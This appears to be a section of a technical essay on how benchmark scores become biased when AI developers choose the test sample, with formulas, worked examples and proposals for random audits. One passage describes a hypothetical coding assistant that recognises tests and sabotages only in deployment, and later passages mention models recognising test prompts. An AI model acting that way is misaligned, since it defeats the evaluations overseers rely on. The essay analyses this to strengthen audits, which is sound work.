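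With so few benchmarks, the test could easily miss a difference that matters. An average p-value of 0.22 suggests that the estimate of 0.12 has a standard error of roughly 0.10 to 0.16, depending on whether the test was two-sided or one-sided. For such a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, the true difference would have to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress. The ten best models were all within about 0.2 units of one another, so an effect too small for this test to detect reliably could still reorder them.

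Ho and colleagues counted a benchmark as reported if any of eight developers had published a result on it at least once, which weakens the test further. A developer could publish its good scores on such a benchmark and omit its bad ones without changing the classification. Some of the scores also come from Epoch AI's own tests, which include results that developers might have chosen not to publish. The study is therefore better at detecting training towards popular benchmarks than at detecting selective reporting.

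A significant difference would not have proved manipulation either, because developers may report benchmarks for the skills they have worked hardest to improve. The result makes large inflation across the industry less likely. It is weak evidence about whether one developer picked its best results for one release, because the estimate averages over many models and developers.

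## Which results hold when the developer chooses the sample

The formulas for bias and variance hold under the same five conditions no matter who draws the sample. A developer who chooses the sample can meet or violate each condition.

| Condition | How a developer can break it | What then fails | Evidence from earlier sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator declares the target before seeing results | Name no target, or pick one that suits the results | The bias of a score has no definite size | Rewriting SWE-bench problems to match real requests lowered solve rates by 6.4 points |
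| Someone records each item's selection probability | Pick items by judgement | Exact weights, and with them the unbiased estimate and its variance formula | Only 17.1% of reviewed benchmarks drew any items at random |
| The proposal covers the target | Leave out a type of request | No weights can remove the bias, and the estimated error does not include it | One weighted failure rate was nearly 80 times too low because the sample lacked the model's usual failures |
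| The sampling rule does not use results that the estimate leaves out | Discard failed items, or publish the best of several results | Weights based on item features, and the usual confidence interval | Private testing of many versions on Chatbot Arena |
| The score function is the same in testing and in use | Train on test items, or submit a special version | Every weighted estimate, even with exact weights | Training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard but did not raise its MMLU score |

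Letting the developer choose the sample does not by itself invalidate the results. Waymo chooses its own proposal distribution but records the probabilities, so its estimates are unbiased if the other conditions hold. If a developer or an independent laboratory picked its favourite questions by hand, it could not calculate the exact weights.

Recording the probabilities doesn't fully prevent a developer from inflating an estimate, because an estimate can be right on average but too high in nearly every sample. This happened in the earlier example where the proposal almost never included a type that made up 5% of deployed use. A developer could choose such a proposal on purpose and still publish every probability.

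Active testing uses earlier results to choose the next item, which does no harm because those results stay in the estimate. Random sampling gives no protection if the developer can repeat the draw. Publishing only the highest of ten scores from random samples inflates the score, just as publishing the best of ten equally good versions does. Pooling the samples would give an unbiased score.

The choice of target can change which model ranks first. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorts 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks by features such as subject and skill, so that an evaluator can assemble a test for a stated purpose. Among 15 open models, Qwen3-Next-80B ranked first on a general mix of English items, but the smaller Qwen3-30B ranked first on a mix designed for a legal chatbot. Both rankings may be correct for their targets. A developer who can choose the target after seeing the results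 could advertise either model as the best.

A developer also affects the score function by choosing a test's format. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares two versions of a test of practical virology knowledge. In OpenAI's report on its o3 model, where each question required one correct answer, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. When the test's makers later required models to identify all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The single-answer format hid an improvement that no reweighting of the questions would have revealed. The makers recommended the harder format only after OpenAI's report, so this isn't evidence that OpenAI picked the easier one to hide the improvement.

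In the worst case, the tested system changes its behaviour. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, recall the diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. They also consider an AI coding assistant that passes 1,000 tests without producing insecure code. Before testing, its developer thinks the assistant is equally likely to be safe or to sabotage 1% of tasks. If a sabotaging assistant acted the same way in tests as in use, a clean result would cut the probability of sabotage to less than one in 20,000. If it recognised every test and behaved well, the probability would stay at 50%. If it recognised 99% of the tests, it would act as it does in use in only ten of them, and a clean result would lower the probability only to 47%.

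### Whether the bias cancels between models

A common defence of benchmarks is that users mainly want to know which model is better, and any bias cancels when two models take the same test. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes good evidence for this from image classification. Researchers built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web data that resembles ImageNet only in size, and trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although accuracies generally do not carry over from one dataset to another. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) concludes that ImageNet supports claims about rankings better than claims about error rates, and *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) found that changing the make-up of the test data affected rankings less than absolute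 performance.

The covariance formula shows when cancellation works. For two models with score functions f_A and f_B, the error in the measured difference is

E_q[f_A − f_B] − E_p[f_A − f_B] = Cov_p(q/p, f_A − f_B).

The bias in the measured difference between two models is zero if how overrepresented an item is in the sample is unrelated to the difference between the models' scores on it. Giving both models the same items does not guarantee this.

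In the running example, model A succeeds on 95% of routine, 70% of intermediate and 20% of hard requests, and model B on 90%, 75% and 50%. Over deployed requests, A succeeds more often, at 87.5% to B's 85.75%. B's developer could publish a test with 70% routine, 20% intermediate and 10% hard items, which looks similar to the true mix of 80%, 15% and 5%. On this test B scores 83.0% and A scores 82.5%. Both scores are below the true rates, so the test does not look designed to favor B. But it understates A's success rate by 5 points and B's by only 2.75, and this difference of 2.25 points is larger than A's true lead of 1.75.

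The limit on the bias of a single score also applies to a difference. If the difference between two models varies across the target with a standard deviation of σ_d, the sample cannot reverse a true lead of Δ as long as

χ²(q‖p) < (Δ/σ_d)².

For selection by type, σ_d is 8.1 points, so A's lead is safe only if the divergence is below 0.047. B's developer needed a divergence of 0.079. With the same σ_d, a 10-point lead would hold at any divergence up to 1.5. Large leads therefore tend to carry over from one test to another, which may be why the ImageNet rankings did, but small leads often do not.

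In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested this on five benchmarks with models from five open families, such as Llama and Qwen. They looked for items on which models from some families do better than models from other families with the same estimated abilities. They then kept the half of each benchmark with the smallest family differences, weighting the items to preserve the mix of subjects and difficulty. The table shows how often this reversed the order of two models from different families whose original scores were within one point of each other. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random halves with the same mix.

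| Benchmark | Close pairs reversed by the selected half | Close pairs reversed by a typical random half |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, the original order of a close pair of models predicted the new order hardly better than chance. Among all pairs from different families, only 2.5% to 4.2% changed order. The selection kept the mix of subjects and difficulty the same, so an evaluator who compared the two tests on those features would have no reason to expect different rankings. Zheng and Yang chose items to reduce differences between families, and no family gained consistently. A developer that chose items to favour its own model could probably reverse larger leads.

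Bigger changes in content have bigger effects on rankings. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, 29.5% of pairs among the 15 models swap places between science questions and questions on art and sports. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) found that just reweighting a benchmark's prompts moved some models by as many as five places.

The bias cancels least well when a developer selects items based on one model's results. In the earlier example, discarding half of the items that a model failed raised its score from 87.5% to 93.3%. If an equally good second model fails the same items, its score rises equally and the bias cancels. If it shares only half of the first model's failures, it scores 90.0% and appears 3.3 points worse. If the two models' failures are independent, the second model's score stays at 87.5%, giving the first a false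 lead of 5.8 points.

### How strong the selection would have to be

An outsider who does not know how the developer chose the items can still ask how strong the selection would have to be to overturn a result. Let π₁ be the average probability that a case the model passes enters the sample, and π₀ the same for a case it fails. With a true success rate of μ, the sample contains passes and failures in the ratio μπ₁ to (1 − μ)π₀, so in a large sample

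reported odds = true odds × π₁/π₀.

If the developer was at most Λ times as likely to include an item the model passed as one it failed, the true odds of success are at least the reported odds divided by Λ.

This is a special case of a method by Aronow and Lee, which *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) describes and extends. The method assumes that the largest inclusion probability is at most Λ times the smallest, then finds the weights within that limit that give the lowest or highest average. For a pass/fail score, the lowest average comes from counting each pass once and each failure Λ times.

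The flattering sample, which had 95% routine items and no hard ones, gave an expected score of 93.75%, or odds of 15 to 1. The true score of 87.5% has odds of 7 to 1, so Λ is 15/7, or about 2.14. The developer could reach this ratio by choosing items by type, without looking at any results. The table gives the lowest true score compatible with each of several reported scores.

| Reported score | Λ = 1.5 | Λ = 2.14 | Λ = 5 | Λ = 10 |
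|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72.7% | 65.1% | 44.4% | 28.6% |
| 93.75% | 90.9% | 87.5% | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| 99% | 98.5% | 97.9% | 95.2% | 90.8% |

The same calculation gives the smallest Λ that would undermine a claim. The reported success rate of 93.75% is odds of 15 to 1. A buyer who needs 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, can divide 15 by 9 to find that a Λ of 1.67 would bring the reported rate down to that minimum. Comparisons are easier to undermine. If a developer reports 93% on items it chose and a rival scores 91% on a random sample, a Λ of 1.31 is enough to erase the lead.

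The sample alone cannot show what Λ is, because it doesn't include the discarded items, but the developer's records might. If they show that an editor discarded half of the failures, the ratio is exactly 2.

Other facts about the target can narrow the range. *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (Tudball, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) adds constraints such as survey response rates and known population averages. For a benchmark, the target shares of each type can serve as constraints. Weighting the equal-thirds benchmark by type gives 87.5%, and a ratio of 1.5 applied to that overall score would allow a true score as low as 82.4%. Applying the same ratio within each type raises the lower limit to 84.0%. Miratrix and colleagues narrow their ranges by assuming, for example, that exam marks follow a symmetric distribution, but they note that such assumptions are rarely available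 for outcomes such as pass or fail.

Every such limit depends on Λ being finite. In the extreme case Kaur describes, a model fails only on requests that the test almost never includes but that make up nearly all of deployed use. A test with no failures then sets no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. Assuming a finite value for Λ gives one. For example, no failures in 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, gives a 95% upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate for the distribution the test was drawn from. If failures were up to ten times less likely to be included than passes, the limit for deployment is about 5.5%.

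### Drawing part of the sample from the target

A developer can keep most of its own sampling scheme and still satisfy coverage by drawing a share α of the items from the target distribution. As with any defensive mixture, no importance weight can then exceed 1/α.

This rule protects against the proposal designed to miss a type that makes up 5% of deployed use. With α = 0.3, a sample of 300 has only a 1% chance of missing that type. A regulator or customer could demand a minimum α without knowing what the developer might want to hide.

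The mixture can also correct the bias in the flattering sample. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 items are random deployed requests and the other 9,000 have the flattering mix. The sample then has about 9,350 routine, 600 intermediate and 50 hard items, with weights of 0.86, 2.5 and 10. If the evaluator fixes these numbers in advance, the weighted score has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, about the same as for 5,700 random requests. The 1,000 random requests alone would give a standard error of 1.05 points. The developer's items therefore make the estimate much more precise, even though their raw score is 6.25 points too high.

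That gain depends on the developer drawing its items at random within each type. If it picked routine items that were easier than usual, and the model passed 98% of them instead of 95%, the weighted score would be 2.2 points too high, or five times its standard error. The evaluator could notice this by comparing the developer's routine items with the roughly 800 routine requests drawn from the target, whose success rate has a standard error of 0.8 points. But the evaluator could no longer trust the weights after finding the difference.

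### Correcting the developer's results with a random audit

An audit sample is a set of items that someone other than the developer draws at random from the target. It makes the developer's selection probabilities unnecessary. The evaluator uses the developer's results only to build a predictor g(x), which estimates the chance of success on any request, and then corrects the predictor's errors with n audited requests:

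(average of g over the target) + (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)].

The correction averages E_p[f] − E_p[g], so the sum is unbiased however badly the developer chose its items, provided the evaluator fixes g before seeing the audit results. Its variance is

Var_p(f − g)/n,

which is the variance of the part of the score that the developer's data fail to predict.

*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (Shi, Liu and Zhou, 2026) uses a doubly robust correction of this kind when the sample with reliable labels does not come from the target, so its weights have to be estimated. In a random audit the correct weight is known to be 1, so errors in the predictions cannot cause bias.

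For the flattering sample, the predictor would be 95% for routine requests and 70% for intermediate ones. The developer's data contain no hard requests, so the evaluator might guess 70% for those too. The predictions then average 90.0% over the target. In the audit, the model passes only about 20% of hard requests, which lowers the estimate by 2.5 points on average, to 87.5%. The table shows the results of auditing 300 requests with this predictor and with better ones.

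| Predictor | Standard error (percentage points) | Random requests with the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.91 | 300 |
| Rates from the flattering sample, with 70% guessed for hard requests | 1.73 | 367 |
| Correct rate for every type | 1.61 | 423 |
| Predicts half of the variance | 1.35 | 600 |
| Predicts 80% of the variance | 0.85 | 1,500 |

The developer's 10,000 results thus save the auditor only 67 requests. The auditor can tell which requests are routine but not which 5% of those the model will fail, and more items from the same source would not help. To save many more requests, the developer would have to supply data that predict success on individual requests.

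The evaluator also needs the average prediction over the target, but can obtain it without marking any answers. Estimating this average by sorting 10,000 logged requests by type would add an error of only 0.1 points. A misleading predictor could make the estimate less precise than the audit alone. The evaluator can largely prevent this by multiplying g by a coefficient in both places where it appears, like the λ in prediction-powered active testing.

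An audit also tests the developer's claim directly. With about 220 random requests, the audit's 95% interval would exclude the developer's flattering score of 93.75% about four times out of five. For rare failures, the auditor would have to oversample risky requests and record the sampling probabilities, as Waymo does.

### What an auditor needs

Both designs require random draws from deployed requests, and usually only the developer has the logs. Privacy can also exclude part of the traffic, as it did in OpenAI's simulations. If such exclusions covered 20% of a model's traffic and the model scored 87.5% on the rest, its score over all traffic could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. Requests from the same user also tend to succeed or fail together. If results from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, then under the standard correction that Kaur recommends, ten requests from each of 30 users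 give only as much precision as about 158 independent requests, rather than 300.

The developer must not learn in advance what the auditor will draw. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a company that reports a figure to a regulator in 12 successive rounds. When the company knew which rounds the regulator would check, it overstated the figure by 5 points in the others and showed no discrepancy in any audit. This strategy stopped working when the regulator drew the rounds at random and kept the draw private. If a regulator checks four of the 12 rounds at random and a company misreports in four, there is a 14% chance that none of the misreported rounds is checked.

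Burnat and Davidson also simulated a company that based its reports on fewer cases. When the true rate is around 40%, the usual 95% margin is 3 points for 1,000 cases and nearly 10 points for 100, so a 5-point overstatement is detectable with 1,000 cases but not with 100. Requiring a minimum sample size prevents this. Their simulations show which tricks can work against which rules, but not how often companies use those tricks.

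In an AI audit, the auditor should also make the private draw after the developer has finalized the model, since otherwise the developer could train on the items. If the auditor sends items through the developer's servers, the developer can read them, so each item is safe to use only once. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep test collections under controlled access, which protects the questions before the test but not necessarily after it. Using fresh requests from the logs avoids reuse, although the developer may already have trained on those conversations.

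A test built from real requests is also harder for a model to recognise, as OpenAI's simulations showed. Rewriting existing test prompts hides the test less well, since the probe used by Xiong and colleagues still classified most rewritten prompts as tests. For agents that use tools, the auditor would also have to reproduce the working environment.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in 2026, requires large developers, starting in 2028, to pay for an annual independent audit of their compliance, but its audit provisions do not specify who chooses the tests.
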